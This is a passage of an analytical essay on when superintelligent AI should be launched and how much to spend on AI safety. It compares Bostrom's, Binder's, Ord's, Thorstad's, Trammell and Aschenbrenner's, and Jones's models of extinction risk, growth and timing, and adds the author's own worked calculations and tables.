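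Bostrom has answered similar complaints by saying that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He regards it as one party in a "moral parliament", a way of giving weight to several ethical theories when nobody knows which is right. In earlier papers he worked out what follows from the impersonal view, and he sees value in doing the same for the person-affecting view. This is a reasonable defence of the calculations but a weaker one of the abstract, which opens with the surgery comparison as a plain fact and mentions the person-affecting view only afterwards. When a patient dies in surgery, their family and the rest of the world carry on, so the comparison holds only for someone who doesn't mind whether the world carries on.

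Häggström's other main criticism is that the model counts people's well-being but not most of their preferences. He guesses that ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He reports no survey, but most people do seem to want humanity to continue, and a person-affecting view could count that wish because the people who hold it already exist. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but only their concern for people already alive. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their parents, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

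How strongly people care about later generations is harder to establish. Bostrom argues that governments act more as if they were serving current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He is surely right, since governments spend far more on present services than on preventing distant harms. But they also plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and giving future people less weight is very different from not caring whether there are any.

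Even a modest concern for the future makes the best delay much longer. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people would wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected remaining life to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost twenty years, and the risk would fall to about 6% (own calculation, without discounting).

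## Counting future generations

If people who will live in the future count as much as people alive now, the loss from extinction is far greater than eight billion lives, because extinction also prevents every later life. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) works out what this implies for the speed of technological progress. He supposes that the galaxies nearest to ours contain about 10¹³ stars and that each star could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling them then loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

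Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, even though these figures seem to make haste more valuable than almost any charity. A delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if civilisation could last even one billion, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years.

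The argument depends on how long the future could last rather than on the enormous population figures, which increase the losses from delay and from extinction in the same proportion. It also requires a very low discount rate. Similarly, in Jones's models, greater patience lowers the break-even risk when utility has a ceiling.

### When faster progress has lasting value

Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, turns the comparison into formulas. He plots the value of human life in each year as a curve, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left. The effect on the total depends on what happens to the end of the curve:

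- *The end date stays the same.* An asteroid, for example, arrives on the same day whatever people do. Humanity skips a year at today's level and gains a year at the final level. The gain is (v₁ − v₀) × t, where v₀ is the value of a year now, v₁ is the value of a year at the end, and t is the number of years gained.
- *The end comes sooner too.* This happens if people eventually invent something that kills everyone. Humanity skips a year at today's level and gets nothing in return, so the change is −v₀ × t.

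Neither formula includes the length of the future, so a head start is worth no more to a civilisation that lasts a billion years than to one that lasts a thousand, unless the longer-lived one reaches a higher level of wellbeing. But reducing the risk of extinction becomes more valuable the longer the future is.

Suppose a year of human life is worth 1 unit today and soon settles at 10 units for a million years. If the end date is fixed, a one-year delay loses 9 units, while raising the chance of survival by one in a million gains about 10. If the future could last T years, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it raises the chance of survival by more than about 1/T, however good life becomes. For a thousand-year future, the threshold is about a tenth of a percentage point (own calculation).

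Ord applies the same reasoning to progress studies in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Historians have good evidence that progress improved people's lives, but that evidence can't show whether progress also brings humanity's end closer. Economists usually miss this problem because their models assume an infinite future, in which there is always a better year to bring forward. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme. He concludes that the usual case for speeding up every kind of progress is incomplete, though he accepts that progress may still be much better than stagnation.

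A commenter in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* objected that Ord seems to assume a discount rate of zero. Ord had already argued in his essay that, with a positive rate, the case for speed would depend on society's impatience and its neglect of the people who live at the end. That is a strong reply to Cowen, who also refuses to discount well-being, but a weaker one to economists who think some impatience is reasonable.

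Ord also notes an exception, which is that advancing progress can be good even if it brings humanity's end closer, provided that humanity avoids the risks it would have faced in the skipped years. AI might help avoid such risks by protecting people from war or engineered plagues, so the best time to launch it depends partly on how dangerous the world is without it.

### Binder's timing model

In 2021 Binder published a simple model of this choice, which Bostrom summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The model weighs the state risk of waiting against the transition risk of launching. Each year without superintelligence carries a probability h of extinction from other causes. A successful launch ends those dangers and lets humanity fulfil its potential, while a failed launch kills everyone. The only aim is to maximise the chance of success.

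If the AI risk starts at p₀ and safety work lowers it at a rate k, the chance of a good outcome from launching after t years is:

e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))

The first part is the chance that humanity survives the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then succeeds. Waiting helps as long as the second part rises faster, in proportion, than the first part falls. The best time to launch is when the AI risk has dropped to:

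p* = h / (h + k)

The model supports long delays but not a permanent ban. If the background risk never falls, humanity will eventually go extinct without AI, so even a very dangerous launch gives better odds of survival than waiting forever.

### One example on both views

Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. Binder's planner takes the impersonal view and waits about 30 years, until the AI risk is 1%. On the person-affecting view, the relevant danger of waiting is that people now alive will die before the launch, at a rate of 2.5% a year. Under Bostrom's formula, launching is then justified once the AI risk falls to 19%, after three to four months.

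| | Best date on the person-affecting view | Ten-year wait | Best date on the impersonal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of wait | 3.5 months | 10 years | 30 years |
| AI risk at launch | 19% | 7% | 1% |
| Humanity's chance of a good outcome | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| Average remaining life of people now alive | 1,120 years | 1,019 years | 675 years |

*Own calculation, without discounting. The risk falls continuously at a rate of 0.10, so it drops by 9.5% in the first year. Bostrom's own table uses a full 10%, which lengthens the shortest wait to eight months.*

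Almost all of the gap between 1% and 19% comes from whose deaths count against waiting. Replacing 0.1% with 2.5% in Binder's formula raises the limit from 1% to 20%. The limit then falls to 19% because people would still sometimes die after a successful launch.

On the impersonal view, each death during the wait is a loss, but later generations still get to live. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) similarly distinguishes two reasons for impatience, individual mortality and the risk of extinction. People who aren't purely selfish can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but having children doesn't protect against extinction.

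The impersonal result is sensitive to the background risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks the commonly used figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. The best wait is 53 years if the background risk is 0.01% a year, and about eight years if it is 1%. The two views differ even more when safety progress is slow. If the AI risk falls by only 1% a year and the background risk is 0.1%, the impersonal planner waits 79 years and the person-affecting planner launches immediately (own calculation).

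A policymaker who gives some weight to both views can choose a date between the extremes. Waiting ten years instead of 3.5 months shortens the average remaining life of people now alive by 9% but raises humanity's chance of a good outcome by 11 percentage points. Waiting another 20 years adds only four more points and shortens their expected remaining life by a third.

### If the danger never goes away

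The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the impersonal argument without denying that future people count. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think the danger is high have less reason to treat reducing it as overwhelmingly important. Suppose each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction, forever. People who survive this century's danger can then expect the future to be worth about v/r, counting this century. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is:

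f × r × (v / r) = f × v

The value of cutting the risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is to begin with. Halving it is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating it is worth only one century. The value of a one-percentage-point cut does depend on the starting risk: it is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%, but half a century when it is 2%.

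In Thorstad's analogy, a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a single weekend should make great efforts to survive it. If the same odds continue every day for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

More generous assumptions about the future don't change the result much. If the risk is 20% a century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth only about half a century. The value becomes very large only if humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

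Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will bring such a drop in risk, but he sets aside the possibility that AI will in a footnote. Several people objected to this omission after Harris (2023) outlined the paper in *Summary*. One commenter, Larks, wrote that AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another, titotal, replied that even an AI that permanently halved a 20% risk would raise the value of the future only from four centuries to nine. Wei Dai asked what could keep threatening a civilisation that had already discovered every important technology and built defences against all known dangers.

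Wei Dai's question is a good one, but the future can have a very high expected value even if nobody is confident of the answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that successful AI lowers the risk to 0.01% a century, and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20%. Cutting today's risk by one percentage point would then add about ten centuries to the expected future, 200 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20% (own calculation).

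Thorstad's argument also affects the timing of AI much less than the choice between charities. Suppose a risk of 20% a century continues forever, with or without AI, and AI makes life so good that the years before it hardly matter. The impersonal planner in the earlier example would still wait 22 years, and longer if AI improved life less (own calculation). Someone persuaded by Thorstad should therefore stop treating extinction risk as more important than every other cause, but could still support slowing AI for decades.

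### Small probabilities of enormous value

Another objection is to the arithmetic itself. Häggström quotes a claim from a 2013 paper by Bostrom that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This requires at least 10¹⁶ lives to be at stake. Balfour, in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, imagines a mugger who uses such research to rob someone committed to maximising expected value. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger will save humanity is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, so by that standard the victim should hand over the money (own calculation).

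Cowen put a similar problem to MacAskill in the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022). A demon offers a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it all. Taking the bet ten times raises expected value by 22%, but leaves about a one-in-800 chance that anything survives (own calculation). Cowen would refuse even one bet. MacAskill was also inclined to refuse such gambles, but he found refusal hard to justify because it seems to imply that the future is already nearly as good as it could be.

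Cowen concludes that utilitarian reasoning works for medium-sized questions such as rent control but fails for the very largest. When MacAskill asked whether it stops working at a thousand lives, a million or a billion, Cowen had no precise answer. His position is also awkward for his own case for growth, which relies on adding up benefits over centuries.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill address the worry about tiny probabilities and argue that their conclusions hold under different attitudes to risk. Mogensen points out in *Staking Our Future* that even if one policy is best for the far future, it doesn't follow that anyone is obliged to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the obligation comes from how much is at stake, but a government might reasonably think it owes more to its own citizens.

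The problem of tiny probabilities is more serious for a donor whose gift might cut the risk by one part in a billion than for a government deciding whether to delay AI. In the earlier example, the first year of safety work lowers the risk by almost two percentage points. Even if the government counts only the next thousand years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about a tenth of a point. The government can therefore justify that delay without appealing to galaxies or 10¹⁶ lives, but it needs evidence that the delay would make AI safer.

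### The person-affecting reply

Defenders of the person-affecting view can reject the impersonal calculation because nobody is worse off for never having existed. Large policies also change who has children and when, so different people are born under different policies. As Bostrom explains in a footnote, this means that a policy usually makes no particular future person better or worse off.

This view is harder to accept if humanity faces more than one such choice, because the risks compound. Suppose five generations in a row each had a technology that promised them very long lives at a 19% risk of extinction. If each generation considered only itself and went ahead, humanity would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving all five (own calculation).

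The main idea of Bostrom's 2026 paper goes back to the last section of *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom argued there that people who count only the living should care about speed as well as safety, because the living might die of old age before the benefits arrive. He added that this depends on some of the living surviving long enough to enjoy an advanced civilisation. If none did, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, and preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

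The disagreement between the two views therefore depends partly on how much AI would lengthen lives. If a successful launch added 20 years to the average life instead of more than a thousand, the person-affecting planner in the example would wait 11 years, until the AI risk was below 7% (own calculation). A government that doubts AI will end ageing has reason to accept a delay of about a decade, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

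## Checking whether faster growth raises or lowers total risk

The break-even risk matters only if growth and safety conflict, and they may not. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that some existing technologies are already dangerous, so stagnation is dangerous too. The December 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk of catastrophe is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster technological growth makes people both richer and safer, so a policymaker faces no trade-off.

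Growth advocates have taken up the paper, though the work began within effective altruism. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, for example, uses it to present faster AI as the solution to AI risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner posted the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold 2019), on the effective altruism web forum during a fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In that draft and the 2020 working paper, society divides its researchers between consumption and safety, and faster growth raises the danger at first but improves humanity's odds in the long run. Trammell joined as co-author for the 2024 version, which uses a simpler model and limits the claim to an acceleration of all technology at once. The 2025 version looks for the safest growth rate and allows that growth can be too fast.

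### The area under the hazard curve

A hazard curve plots the yearly risk of catastrophe over time. Humanity's chance of never suffering a catastrophe depends on the whole area under the curve:

chance of survival = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(t) dt

δ is the hazard rate, and X is the area under its curve over time, or cumulative risk. If δ falls towards zero fast enough, X stays finite and humanity has some chance of a very long future. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain eventually.

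Trammell and Aschenbrenner first suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Nuclear weapons raise it, for example, and vaccines lower it. If Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, cumulative risk is:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Moving through any range of technology twice as fast halves the cumulative risk from that range, because people spend half as long there. Acceleration also brings the most dangerous years sooner and makes the yearly risk jump, so anyone living through it could easily think it was making catastrophe more likely. It is a mistake to judge a policy by the yearly risk instead of the risk added up over all the years.

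If technology stopped permanently at a level with any positive hazard, the area under the hazard curve would grow forever and humanity could not survive indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that resetting the world to 1924 might lower the yearly risk, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster. Disaster could still be a very long time away. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting another 690 years and a one-in-ten chance of lasting 2,300 (own calculation).

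This reverses the usual positions in the debate, because longtermists have the most reason to hurry through a dangerous period, since they care most about what comes after it. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. The case for hurrying also requires that the danger eventually fades. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration can't worsen the long-run odds. But it could bring the catastrophe forward by centuries and prevent all the lives that people would have lived in between.

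### Why richer societies buy more safety

Nothing so far explains why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that people choose how much danger to accept. Technology makes a consumption level of A possible, but society consumes only a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, perhaps by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate becomes:

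δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard, α measures how fast the hazard rises with technology if policy stays the same, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces it. In the paper's illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard, while giving up half of possible consumption cuts it to a quarter. A society that does both consumes as much as before and faces half the original hazard.

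A planner should give up consumption to make catastrophe less likely until giving up another 1% would reduce welfare as much as the lower risk raises it. As in Jones's models, richer people have more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from extra consumption. If utility curvature (γ) is 1.5, giving up 1% of consumption reduces welfare half as much once people are four times as rich (own calculation). A society therefore adopts new technologies freely while it is poor, which raises the hazard, and restricts them once it is rich, which lowers it. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have used the same reasoning to explain why pollution first grows and then shrinks as countries develop.

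With steady exponential growth in technology, the hazard falls fast enough for survival only if γ is above 1. Under log utility, where γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, so its sum over time is infinite. Log utility also justified enormous gambles in Jones's models, similarly because the value of extra consumption falls too slowly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with 2% growth, a 2% discount rate, a γ of 1.5 and a current hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks at just under 0.2% about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology improved by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage, the hazard would fall too slowly and catastrophe would again be certain (own calculation).

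These numbers give little support to the case for unrestricted growth. More than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk comes after the peak, because the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year and takes some 170 years to halve. People also have to give up most of what technology offers. In the long run, possible consumption grows by 2% a year but actual consumption by only 0.8% (own calculations). Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that they are not arguing against regulation, since growth helps partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. Their argument does not support the view, which they suggest Andreessen may hold, that society should never sacrifice much for safety.

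*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds support for both sides in this kind of model. Faster growth can shorten the dangerous period before people are rich enough to pay for safety. But if societies put safety ahead of growth as they get richer, safety may already deserve more weight than faster growth.

### When faster technology makes survival impossible

Acceleration lowers the total risk only if safety keeps up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve with time, on a schedule that faster technology does nothing to speed up:

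δ = A × x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2) and A = (1 + t)^k

The hazard is then (1 + t)^(k−2). The area under this curve is finite if k is below 1 and infinite otherwise, so raising k from below 1 to above 1 cuts the chance of surviving forever to zero. Suppose t is in decades and the hazard starts at 10% a decade. Raising the pace k from 0.5 to 1.5 then lowers humanity's chance of surviving forever from 82% to zero, and its chance of surviving the first century from 87% to 63% (own calculation).

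AI safety might resemble the counterexample, because laws and trust between governments can take years to build however fast computers improve. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter cites Wei Dai's argument that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI, so slower growth leaves more time for the harder task. Another commenter replies that safety depends on the resources people devote to it, and that extra time doesn't help a society too poor or reckless to use it. Both can be right about different kinds of safety work. More money can buy more computers for safety researchers, but it may not help much in negotiating a treaty.

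The general result also requires all technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bringing dangerous technologies forward without doing the same for protective ones does not necessarily lower risk. AI could eventually speed up research of every kind, including vaccine research. But people would have to build the powerful AI first, so its dangers might arrive before the protection it brings.

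### Why AI may be mostly a transition risk

Moving faster reduces state risk because it leaves fewer years in which something can go wrong, but it does not reduce transition risk. A commenter on the 2019 draft compares this to walking or running in the rain. Running keeps a person drier when rain is falling, but if the drops hung motionless in the air, a runner would hit just as many as a walker.

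*Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner's Works in Progress article popularizing his research, uses Bostrom's image of an urn from which each new technology is drawn as a ball, and a black ball destroys humanity. For example, some physicists feared that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. If every ball carries a fixed risk, drawing faster brings the danger forward but does not change the total risk.

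In the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent transition risk by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ. Without a policy response, the effect of speed depends on ζ:

- *ζ below 1.* Faster progress lowers the total risk.
- *ζ equal to 1.* Speed makes no difference, as in Jones's models.
- *ζ above 1.* Experiments are more dangerous at the same time than one after another, so haste raises the total risk.

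If policymakers are already giving up consumption for safety, the threshold rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), because greater danger leads them to give up more. But the model overstates the case for faster growth, as the paper acknowledges, because it assumes that one safety measure protects against many simultaneous dangers. Monitoring sewage for new diseases can protect against many dangers at once, but some measures, such as protective equipment, have to be provided separately for each laboratory.

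The risk from AI may be mostly transition risk, since many people mainly fear that developers will build a system more capable than any human and lose control of it soon afterwards. If the launch goes well, much of that danger is over. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides list "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. AI also creates state risk, because a flawed system that stays in use has new chances to cause harm every month.

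In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models both dangers. Slowing AI without doing more safety research adds months of state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged, so it raises total risk. Slowing helps if developers use the time for research that makes every later system safer. Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of losing control of it. In the model, one policy that puts safety research first cuts this risk to 8%, but only if the research is productive enough, and nobody has measured its productivity in these terms.

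Other recent models have the same structure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard from every later system by almost two-thirds. During a pause, the transition risk stops, while the state risk continues but shrinks as researchers learn more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) concludes that whether the added state risk outweighs the benefit depends on the hazards and the productivity of safety research, not on anyone's preferences. People with opposite values could therefore agree on whether a given slowdown would make AI safer.

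### A worked example

Suppose humanity faces a state risk of 0.2% a year, and at the current pace technology will take a hundred years to end that risk. During that time, people also have to build advanced AI, which carries a one-off risk of 10%. Doubling the pace halves the number of dangerous years but doubles the AI risk, because developers have less time to test their systems.

| | Current pace | Twice the pace |
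|---|---|---|
| Years of state risk | 100 | 50 |
| Total state risk | 18% | 9.5% |
| Transition risk | 10% | 20% |
| Total risk | 26% | 28% |

*Own calculation. The total is one minus the chance of surviving both dangers.*

If state risk were the only danger, doubling the pace of growth would almost halve the total risk. But faster growth also raises the transition risk to 20%, which makes the total slightly higher than with slower growth. The total would be the same at both speeds if faster growth raised the transition risk to only 18.6%.

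The best pace may lie between the two. If the transition risk rises in proportion to speed, total risk is lowest, at 25.4%, when technology advances about 1.3 times as fast as it does now. Up to that point, faster growth makes people richer and safer, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim. But if the state risk is only 0.05% a year, the safest pace is about 0.7 times the current one (own calculation).

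2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes a passage from the December 2025 version in which the safest growth rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk. The post concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes catastrophe more likely. This doesn't follow, because the safest rate could be positive but lower than today's. According to the same passage, faster growth increases transition risk when the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation.

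Decisions about AI will often change its arrival by a few years rather than fifty. If waiting carries a transition risk of 10%, the next table shows the highest transition risk that hurrying can carry without making total risk higher than it would be with waiting.

| Years of state risk avoided by haste | State risk of 0.1% a year | State risk of 0.2% a year | State risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
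| 5 | 10.4% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| 20 | 11.8% | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| 50 | 14.4% | 18.6% | 45.4% |

*Own calculation. A successful launch ends the state risk.*

If the state risk is 0.2% a year, launching AI five years earlier makes people safer only if it adds less than about one percentage point to the transition risk. Anyone who favors hurrying for safety's sake must therefore believe either that the world without AI is very dangerous or that haste barely increases the danger from AI.

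### Whether wealth would really buy safety

According to Harris, Thorstad considers the 2020 paper the best argument that the present danger is temporary. But he objects that risk in its model comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from advances in technology. If so, getting richer might not give people a strong reason to reduce those dangers.

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends the original assumption by arguing that ideas do no direct damage until someone applies them. A civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons or advanced AI and stay safe by never building them. The author calls this a speculative judgement. The argument is more convincing for nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large factories, than for software that people can copy.

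Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 model answers Thorstad because the hazard now rises with technology, but it answers him only in part. Consumption, C, equals A × x, so the hazard also equals δ̄ × C^β / A^(β−α). Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so better technology makes people safer at any fixed level of consumption. If β were less than α, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. Thorstad can therefore restate his objection as a doubt that β exceeds α, since nobody knows whether people could protect themselves from more dangerous future technologies without giving up too much consumption.

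The researcher Carl Shulman, whom a commenter quotes under leopold's post, objects that no global planner sets risk policy and that rivalry can keep the danger high however rich people become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration. They reply that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting, but they also cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy is far from optimal.

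Policy could fail badly even without rivalry. Suppose 25 equal countries each choose their own safety measures and consider only their own citizens' welfare. Each makes the whole sacrifice itself but receives a twenty-fifth of the benefit. With the other numbers unchanged from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, humanity's chance of survival falls from 65% to about 1% (own calculation). Faster growth would still reduce the risk somewhat, because each country would buy more safety as it got richer. If rivalry kept countries from doing so, as Shulman fears, growth would no longer reduce the risk.

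### High peaks and temporary pauses

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that the case for speed fails if the peak of the hazard curve is high enough. The objection in that discussion is that stopping might be better than continuing if risk is still low and a very high peak lies ahead.

In an exchange about the 2019 draft, a commenter took Ord's estimate of a roughly 19% chance of man-made existential catastrophe within a century and guessed that halting growth would cut it to between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell replied that most of that danger comes from technologies that don't exist yet. He guessed that if the current hazard is 1% a century, it comes mostly from things like existing nuclear weapons, and halting growth might lower it only to 0.8%.

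Trammell is right that stopping would do little to reduce today's hazard, but his figures also imply that it could postpone a lot of danger. At 0.8% a century, humanity would take about 2,800 years to accumulate a 20% risk (own calculation). Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries should therefore prefer to stop. A longtermist should still want to go on eventually if lasting safety lies beyond the peak in risk, but could use some of those 2,800 years to make going on less dangerous.

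In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner argues that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety. But other technologies, such as medicine and clean energy, could keep improving if AI were stopped. If Anyone Builds It's *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, which defends a ban on frontier AI, says society does not have to choose between accepting the risks of AI and letting civilisation fade out. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees with Aschenbrenner that standing still isn't safe by default, but adds that it need not be more dangerous than progress.

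A temporary pause also reduces safety much less than permanent stagnation does. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, freezing all technology for ten years at today's hazard of 0.1% a year would lower humanity's chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. At the same hazard, a ten-year pause on AI would make people safer overall if it cut the transition risk from 10% to below about 9% (own calculations).

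## Paying for safety before giving up growth

Safety work can sometimes remove the same risk as a pause without holding back growth. A policymaker who considers only going ahead or stopping may therefore reject AI that would be worth having if it were made safer. Suppose AI would raise growth to 10% a year but has a one-off 6% chance of killing everyone. In Jones's earlier model, with γ at 2, the break-even risk is 4.9%, so stopping is better. If safety work cut the risk to 4%, going ahead would be better, even if the work cost a tenth of GDP for ten years, because that cost would lower the break-even risk only to about 4.7% (own calculation).

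### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people exposed to it. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might make sense.

The comparison is only suggestive. People who stayed at home in 2020 were partly protecting themselves, but nobody can buy private protection against extinction. Jones adds that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount. On the other hand, Covid mostly killed old people, so a typical death took away fewer years of life than one in an extinction would.

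A more direct estimate uses the value of a statistical life and leaves out future generations. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next twenty years, that comes to $5,000 per person per year, or about $1.7 trillion a year for the whole country.

The $5,000 a person each year is the most that people should pay to remove the whole 1% risk. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth only $500.

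### Jones's model

To get from this ceiling to a budget, Jones has to assume how much risk money can remove. In the model, a society divides its income between consumption and safety for T years, and then either everyone dies or the danger is over. If the society spends X years' worth of GDP on safety in total, the risk falls from δ₀ to:

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

Here φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP removes. In the main case, the starting risk is 1%, T is ten years, and φ and ξ are both a half. Spending a full year's GDP on safety then cuts the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. Jones chose these values for illustration, since nobody has measured how well safety spending works.

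Even so, the best budget in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best budget is 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of other assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

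A simple check contradicts these results. Spending the recommended 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, or a quarter of the cost. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption but sets income over the whole ten-year period to 1. On that scale, a life is worth about 12, not 120, so the model overstates the benefits of safety tenfold relative to the costs.

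| Starting risk | Best yearly spending in Jones's model | Best yearly spending with all ten years' costs counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | Nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | Nothing |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

*The first three figures in the middle column are from Jones's March 2025 working paper. The rest are own calculations with his formula and his other main assumptions.*

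When the full cost is counted, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in about one in eight of Jones's simulations, instead of two in three. If the starting risk can be as high as 10%, it is worthwhile in roughly half (own estimates). Jones's large budgets therefore make sense for someone who accepts the AI researchers' median of 5%, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1%, unless spending reduces the risk more than he assumes.

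### How well safety spending has to work

A policymaker can avoid guessing at φ and ξ by asking how much a given budget must reduce risk to be worth spending. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford article about Jones's research (Gilson, 2026). Over ten years, that is about $9,100 a person. At $10 million per life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.09 percentage points (own calculation), which is about a tenth of a 1% risk or a fiftieth of a 5% risk.

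In slides from August 2025, Jones calls a smaller budget of $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". To be justified, one year of this spending has to lower the risk by about one in 34,000 (own calculation). That seems achievable if there is useful safety work to fund, but this is a judgement about the work and can't be derived from the value of a life.

Whether safety spending is cheaper than giving up AI also depends on how well the spending works. On Jones's assumptions, with a starting risk of 1%, the first safety spending costs about 2.9 years of GDP per percentage point of risk removed, and later spending costs more. Suppose giving up AI would remove the whole 1% risk. Under Cowen's forecast, giving it up for thirty years would cost about 3.6 years of today's income, roughly the same as safety spending. With 10% growth for forty years, giving it up would cost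 about 475 years of today's income, though most of that would have gone to people who were already very rich (own calculation). The case for paying for safety first is therefore strongest for those who expect AI to bring very fast growth.

### What people spend now

Actual spending is far below any of these budgets. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $0.57 billion to AI safety in 2025 and, by the bulletin's estimates, will give about $1.85 billion in 2026 (own sums). These totals count some money twice, and more than half of the 2026 figure is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has set aside for catastrophic risks of every kind. They also leave out most of what governments and AI companies spend themselves. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017.

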